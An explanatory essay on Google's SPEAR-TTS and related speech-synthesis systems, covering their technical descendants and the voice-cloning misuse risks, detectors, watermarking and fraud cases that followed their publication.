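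In the main experiments, software converted English spelling into phonemes, the individual sounds of speech. Many languages have no such software. With 15 minutes of transcribed speech, using ordinary letters instead of phonemes raised the character error rate from 2.21% to 3.45%. With 12 hours or more, letters worked slightly better than phonemes.

The journal version also raises the question of whether semantic tokens would work for tonal languages, in which pitch distinguishes words. In Mandarin, for example, *mā* means "mother" and *mǎ* means "horse". Later evidence suggests this concern was justified. *Lexical Tone is Hard to Quantize* (2026) examined speech models similar to w2v-BERT in Mandarin and Yorùbá. The models' activations contained information about tone, but converting them into discrete units removed much of it while mostly preserving the consonants and vowels. A reading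 stage that produced such units could get every consonant and vowel right but give the speaking stage too little information to produce the correct tone, and therefore the correct word.

Some newer systems handle languages with little training data by training on many languages together. *OmniVoice* (2026) lists about 9 hours of training data for Wolof and 13 for Xhosa, alongside nearly 8,500 for Vietnamese. The Wolof and Xhosa amounts are far larger than 15 minutes, but far smaller than the thousands of hours SPEAR-TTS would need in a single language.

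### Faster speech and longer conversations

The speaking stage is slow because it generates acoustic tokens one by one. Six people who worked on SPEAR-TTS, not including Pietquin, addressed this in *SoundStorm* (Borsos, Sharifi and colleagues, 2023). SoundStorm starts with every acoustic token hidden and predicts many of them at once. It keeps the predictions with the highest confidence scores and predicts the rest again. It makes 16 such passes for the first codec layer, which matters most to the sound, and one pass for each of the other 11. It can therefore generate thirty seconds of audio, which contain 18,000 acoustic tokens, in 27 passes.

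SoundStorm is about 100 times faster than AudioLM's acoustic stages on long sequences. It also preserved the voice better, with a speaker similarity of 0.57 to 0.59, compared with 0.46 to 0.48 for AudioLM. For dialogue, the team put a text-reading stage like that of SPEAR-TTS in front of SoundStorm. Given a script and a short recording of the speakers, they produced 30 seconds of conversation in 2 seconds. The text-reading stage took 1.4 of those seconds, so generating the audio was no longer the bottleneck.

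The new reading stage kept the old one's design, but the team trained it on about 100,000 hours of dialogue that an existing speech recogniser had transcribed. Where a good recogniser is available, this is simpler than building a reverse model from 15 minutes of speech. The SPEAR-TTS training method is therefore most useful for languages without a good recogniser, the languages its authors most wanted to help.

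Google later merged the two stages into one model. *Pushing the frontiers of audio generation* (Borsos, Sharifi and Tagliasacchi, 2024) describes this model, which turns a script into two minutes of dialogue in under three seconds. It generates a single stream of codec tokens. Content still comes before sound, because the first tokens of each time step carry the speech sounds and intonation and the last ones carry fine acoustic detail. This research underlies the audio in several Google products, including the podcast-style conversations that NotebookLM makes from a user's documents.

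### What later systems kept

*High-Fidelity Speech Synthesis with Minimal Supervision* (2023) criticized the two-stage design, arguing that its semantic tokens were redundant and hard to predict from text, so errors accumulated, and that its codec tokens lost fine high-frequency detail. Microsoft kept building models without semantic tokens, and *VALL-E 2* (2024) reports speech on a par with human recordings on two standard test sets. The same paper credits SPEAR-TTS's semantic tokens with making better use of training data. This suggests that their main benefit was reducing the need for transcribed speech, and that a system with enough of it could sound just as good without them.

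In a 2026 talk, *Why TTS Models Now Look Like LLMs*, Samuel Humeau of the French AI company Mistral said that most laboratories had nevertheless converged on predicting speech as a sequence of tokens. Mistral's system, which Liu, Tacnet and colleagues (2026) describe in *Voxtral TTS*, still separates semantic from acoustic tokens. It speaks nine languages and can copy a voice from three seconds of audio. In blind tests of voice copying, native speakers preferred it to ElevenLabs Flash v2.5, a commercial competitor, in 68.4% of comparisons.

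Voxtral differs from SPEAR-TTS mainly in how it produces the acoustic tokens. Each 80-millisecond frame has one semantic token and 36 acoustic tokens. A Transformer predicts the semantic token, and a smaller network generates all 36 acoustic tokens together by flow matching, which starts from random numbers and shifts them towards plausible values in eight steps. The Transformer therefore takes 12.5 steps per second of speech, compared with 150 for SPEAR-TTS's speaking stage. Liu and colleagues also tried predicting the acoustic tokens one after another, but listeners preferred flow matching, especially for its expressiveness.

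Voxtral also changes the semantic tokens, learning them from the internal activations of Whisper, a speech recogniser trained on transcribed speech. This ties them more closely to words than w2v-BERT's clusters were.

Other recent systems drop more of the discrete tokens. *CuteTTS* (2026) predicts continuous values instead. *TTSonic* (2026) keeps discrete tokens for the words and intonation, but uses flow matching to turn them into a spectrogram, a chart of how strong each frequency is over time. To copy a voice closely, it places the prompt's spectrogram before the speech it generates, much as SPEAR-TTS does with the prompt's acoustic tokens.

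## What misuse did the authors warn of, and have their safeguards held up?

Borsos and colleagues, who developed AudioLM, and Kharitonov and colleagues, who developed SPEAR-TTS, both warned that people could copy voices to impersonate others and to get past biometric identification, such as a bank's check of a caller's voice. Borsos and colleagues attributed these risks to AudioLM's ability to keep a speaker's voice and intonation. Each team gave its warning jointly, so neither warning is Pietquin's alone.

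The AudioLM paper also warns of two risks unrelated to fraud. Like a text model, AudioLM can reproduce social biases in its training data. It may also fail to match the accent or dialect of speakers from groups under-represented in that data. Borsos and colleagues do not measure either effect.

Neither team tested how well its system could defeat a voice check. These checks typically compare a caller's voice with a stored recording and accept anyone whose similarity score passes a threshold. On average, SPEAR-TTS's copies were less similar to the prompt than a second real recording of the same speaker would be, but how many would pass depends on the threshold and how widely the scores vary.

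### The listening test

The AudioLM team tested whether its continuations could fool people. They prepared 100 ten-second clips from LibriSpeech. Half were entirely real, and in the other half AudioLM had generated everything after the first three seconds. Ten raters, screened for their English, were told that the first three seconds were always real and judged whether the rest was real or generated.

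The raters were right in 51.2% of their 1,000 judgements, when guessing would give 50%. Borsos and colleagues report p = 0.23, which corresponds to a one-sided test and means that people who were guessing would do at least this well about 23% of the time. A two-sided test would give about 0.47. Both tests treat the judgements as independent, but they came from only ten people and 100 clips, so the true uncertainty is probably larger. Still, the raters plainly found the task very hard.

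The conditions differed from those of a fraudulent phone call. The team had passed the real clips through SoundStream too, so raters couldn't identify AudioLM by its compression artefacts. The raters were also listening for fakes, unlike most people answering a phone. But the voices belonged to strangers, while a fraudster may imitate someone the victim knows well.

### The detector

Because listeners did so badly, the team trained a synthetic speech detector. It is a small convolutional network, which slides learned filters across a spectrogram to classify one second of sound at a time. For longer clips, it moves the one-second window forward a quarter of a second at a time and combines the results.

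The team trained the classifier on AudioLM continuations, labelled synthetic, and real speech passed through SoundStream, labelled real. Every AudioLM clip comes out of SoundStream's decoder, which leaves traces in the sound. When the real examples were uncompressed, the classifier could rely on those traces alone, and it quickly reached 100% accuracy. It would have learned to detect the codec, and might have flagged any real recording that someone had compressed. When both sets of examples had gone through SoundStream, it had to find differences in what AudioLM generated, and it still classified 98.6% of a balanced test set correctly.

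Kharitonov and colleagues then tested the same classifier on SPEAR-TTS without retraining it. They made two clips from each test recording, one of SPEAR-TTS speaking the text and one of the real speech after the codec had compressed and rebuilt it. Accuracy fell from 98.6% to 82.5%. The team still wrote that a classifier could "reliably" detect SPEAR-TTS, and expected accuracy to improve if the classifier was trained on the system's own output.

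Whether a detector with 82.5% accuracy is reliable depends on how common synthetic speech is. Suppose a company checks 10,000 clips, 1% of them synthetic, and the detector is equally likely to misclassify real and synthetic speech. The equal error rates are an assumption, because the teams report only overall accuracy.

| | 98.6% accuracy | 82.5% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic clips detected, out of 100 | 99 | 83 |
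| False alarms, out of 9,900 real clips | 139 | 1,733 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 42% | 5% |

At 82.5% accuracy, the company would wrongly flag about 21 real clips for every synthetic one it caught. It could require stronger evidence before flagging a clip, but would then miss more fakes. The detector would be more useful for clips already under suspicion. If half of those were synthetic, 82.5% of the clips it flagged would be too. "Reliably" is therefore too strong a word for screening ordinary calls.

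### Detecting speech from new generators

Later research partly supports the team's hope that retraining would help. *CodecFake* (2024) found that detectors trained on older kinds of synthetic speech struggled to detect speech from codec-based generators. Training on speech from neural codecs brought the equal error rate on VALL-E to 0.4%. This measure, which is 50% for random guessing, is the error rate at the threshold where a detector flags real speech as often as it misses synthetic speech.

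Newer generators are harder to detect. In *Mitigating Proxy-to-Wild Domain Gap in Deepfake Speech*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026) report a detector with an equal error rate of 3.0% on 17 codec-based generators, but 21.8% on 40 others, including more recent designs. They suspect that the longer clips in the second set explain part of the difference. If 1% of clips were synthetic, only about 3.5% of the clips flagged at the 21.8% error rate would be synthetic.

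One difficulty is a shortage of training examples, because most developers don't release their codec-based generators. Researchers often pass real recordings through publicly available codecs instead and label the results as fake. Chen, Du and colleagues (2025) did this with 31 codec models in *CodecFake+*. For testing, they also used speech from 17 real generators, and for 16 of them they collected it from demonstration pages.

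This workaround brings back the problem that the AudioLM team had avoided. Neural codecs also have legitimate uses, such as carrying speech over slow connections, so a detector that treats codec traces as proof of fakery may flag a genuine voice message. Abdullah, Khan and Malik (2026) tested this in *Exposing and Mitigating Neural Codec Vulnerabilities in Audio Deepfake Detection* by passing real and fake speech through seven neural codecs. One detector trained on codec-processed recordings had an equal error rate of 1.0% on one benchmark's original clips but averaged 51.2% on the compressed versions, which is no better than guessing.

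Abdullah and colleagues then trained a detector to represent a clip and its compressed copy in the same way. Its error rate under compression averaged 12.8%, compared with 28.7% for existing systems. Xu (2026), in *What Survives the Codec Shift*, instead used what remains of a recording after software removes the voice. On codecs absent from training, this method's equal error rate was about 61% lower than that of the best retrained competitor.

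Detection is improving, but retraining a detector is easiest for a developer with unlimited samples from its own generator, as Google had with AudioLM. A bank has to detect speech from whatever generator a caller uses.

### Can people recognise a cloned voice?

Listeners are a poor substitute for detection software. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) found that listeners took a clone and the real speaker for the same person in about 80% of comparisons. They recognised AI-generated voices as artificial in only about 60% of cases. The second figure is higher than the 51.2% in the AudioLM test, but the studies used different voices, systems and tasks, so the difference doesn't show that people have improved.

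People may be better at detecting clones of voices they know. *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* (2025) notes that its listeners had never heard the original speakers, and that people form detailed and robust impressions of the voices of partners and friends. This familiarity could help people recognize scams that imitate relatives, though a frightened person on a bad phone line would be listening in worse conditions than a volunteer in an experiment.

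Brief training may not help people detect AI-generated speech. In *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech* (2026), it changed listeners' brain responses to such speech, but they became no better at telling it from real speech. The researchers take this as a reason to develop more specialised training.

Listeners may also notice that something is wrong without realising how much is fake. In *I Hear, Therefore I Trust* (2026), participants as a group judged all five fully synthetic utterances to be only partly synthetic, and classified four of the five real ones correctly. For someone deciding whether to send money, suspecting that part of a call is fake would be enough reason not to send it.

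### Watermarking

A detector relies on traces that a generator leaves unintentionally, and these may fade as generators improve. An audio watermark is an inaudible signal that the developer adds deliberately so that software can later identify the sound. In Google's 2022 blog post, Borsos and Zeghidour called the AudioLM classifier a "crucial first step" and suggested watermarking as a possible later step. The SPEAR-TTS preprint also mentions watermarking, but the journal version does not. Neither team reported adding a watermark to its system.

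Google has since adopted the idea. In a 2024 post on generating two-minute dialogues, the company announced that it was adding its SynthID watermark to audio from those models. Such a watermark can label the output of a company's products even when the speech has no detectable flaws.

To be useful against fraud, a watermark also has to survive deliberate attempts to remove it. *SoK* (2025), a survey of 22 watermarking schemes, notes that developers had often tested their robustness claims against only a few attacks. The survey's team therefore built a common test with 22 types of attack in 109 configurations.

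More recent results are discouraging. In *SweepMark*, Ding, Ma and colleagues (2026) attacked four watermarking methods without access to the watermarking models. Their average success rates on two speech datasets were 92% and 96%, and the words remained largely intact. The results show that an inaudible watermark isn't necessarily durable, but they don't establish how well other methods, including SynthID, would hold up.

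A fraudster can also choose a generator that adds no watermark, so although a watermark is good evidence that a recording is synthetic, its absence is only weak evidence that the recording is real. Legal requirements have the same limitation. India strengthened its rules on labelling and tracing AI-generated content in 2026, according to *When your voice is no longer proof*, an opinion article in the Indian newspaper *The Pioneer* (Seth, 2026). Such rules can make law-abiding companies mark their output, but scammers have good reason to ignore them.

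### Keeping the models private

In October 2022, Borsos and Zeghidour wrote that AudioLM was for research and that they had "no plans to release it more broadly at this time". They did not explicitly give misuse as the reason. In the 2023 journal version of their paper, the SPEAR-TTS team wrote that they had withheld their training code and checkpoints (the files that contain a trained model's parameters) because of concerns about malicious use. The preprint had no such statement.

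Withholding these files kept outsiders from simply downloading and running SPEAR-TTS, but both papers describe the architecture, training procedure and data in detail, and the main speech datasets are public. Kharitonov and colleagues report that pretraining, by far the step that took the most computing, required about 100 TPU-days, meaning 100 days on one of Google's AI chips or one day on 100 of them. That is a serious obstacle for a lone fraudster, but not for a technology company or a well-funded laboratory.

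Others did build and release similar systems. For their detection research, Chen, Du and colleagues used MaskGCT, an open-source generator that they chose because it was available and produced high-quality speech. Like SPEAR-TTS, it has separate reading and speaking stages. It takes its semantic representation from a later version of w2v-BERT, and its acoustic stage follows Google's SoundStorm. MaskGCT differs from SPEAR-TTS by filling in masked tokens in both stages, but it shows how much another team can build from published methods.

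By early 2025, anyone with suitable hardware could run a system of the same general kind. Google's decision may have delayed that, since somebody else had to train and release a model first. It is impossible to say how long any delay lasted, because other laboratories were working on voice copying at the same time.

### Fraud with cloned voices

The warning about impersonation has proved justified. SmarterArticles' blog post *The Three-Second Theft* (2026) recounts a case that American local news covered in 2025. Sharon Brightwell, a retiree in Dover, Florida, answered a call from what sounded like her daughter, crying after a car accident. A man posing as a lawyer then asked for $15,000 in cash for bail. Brightwell gave the money to a courier and discovered the fraud when she reached her daughter, who had been at work all morning.

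Seth describes a similar case from Kolkata, reported in August 2026. A 67-year-old man took a call from someone who sounded exactly like an acquaintance and said that a relative was in hospital. The man transferred 95,990 rupees in less than an hour. Both accounts rely heavily on the victim recognising the voice, so neither conclusively proves cloning, and neither connects the fraud to Google's systems.

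Good figures on the scale of voice-cloning fraud are scarce. According to SmarterArticles, the FBI's annual report on internet crime first counted AI-enabled fraud separately in April 2026, but that category is broader than voice cloning. Seth writes that India has no separate national figure. Banks are concerned enough to warn the public. Punjab National Bank, a state-run Indian bank, did so in October 2026, according to IANS's *PNB warns customers against AI voice cloning, deepfake frauds* (2026).

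In both cases the caller deceived a person, so these cases support the teams' warning about impersonation more directly than their warning about biometric checks. Seth advises people to end such a call and ring the supposed caller on a number they have already saved, a defence that works however good the clone is.

### Was it right to publish the research?

The two teams published their methods but withheld the trained models. One argument for publishing is that the methods have valuable uses. Borsos and colleagues mention helping people with speech impediments and assisting composers, and SPEAR-TTS could make speech technology cheaper for languages with few transcripts. Publication also helped people working on defences. The listening test gave banks and the public measured evidence that a convincing voice is weak proof of identity, and the detector experiment drew attention to codec traces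 years before Abdullah and colleagues showed how badly they could mislead later detectors.

Secrecy at Google would probably not have prevented voice cloning either. Microsoft had already described VALL-E when the SPEAR-TTS preprint appeared.

The case against publishing the methods is that anyone could use them, while the safeguards covered only Google's own models. The fall to 82.5% on a closely related model suggests that a detector trained on AudioLM offers limited protection against systems built by others. The people whose voices are copied, and those who lose money, had no say in the decision. Speech synthesis that needs very little transcribed data could also bring voice cloning to languages in which detectors have had little testing. CodecFake+, for example, contains only English.

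Withholding models also hinders defenders, and is one reason they train on compressed recordings and take test samples from demonstration pages. Developers could help by giving detection researchers controlled access to unreleased generators, or a large and varied set of their output. This would not help with generators whose makers refuse to cooperate, but it would let researchers train on real examples of synthetic speech without making the models public.
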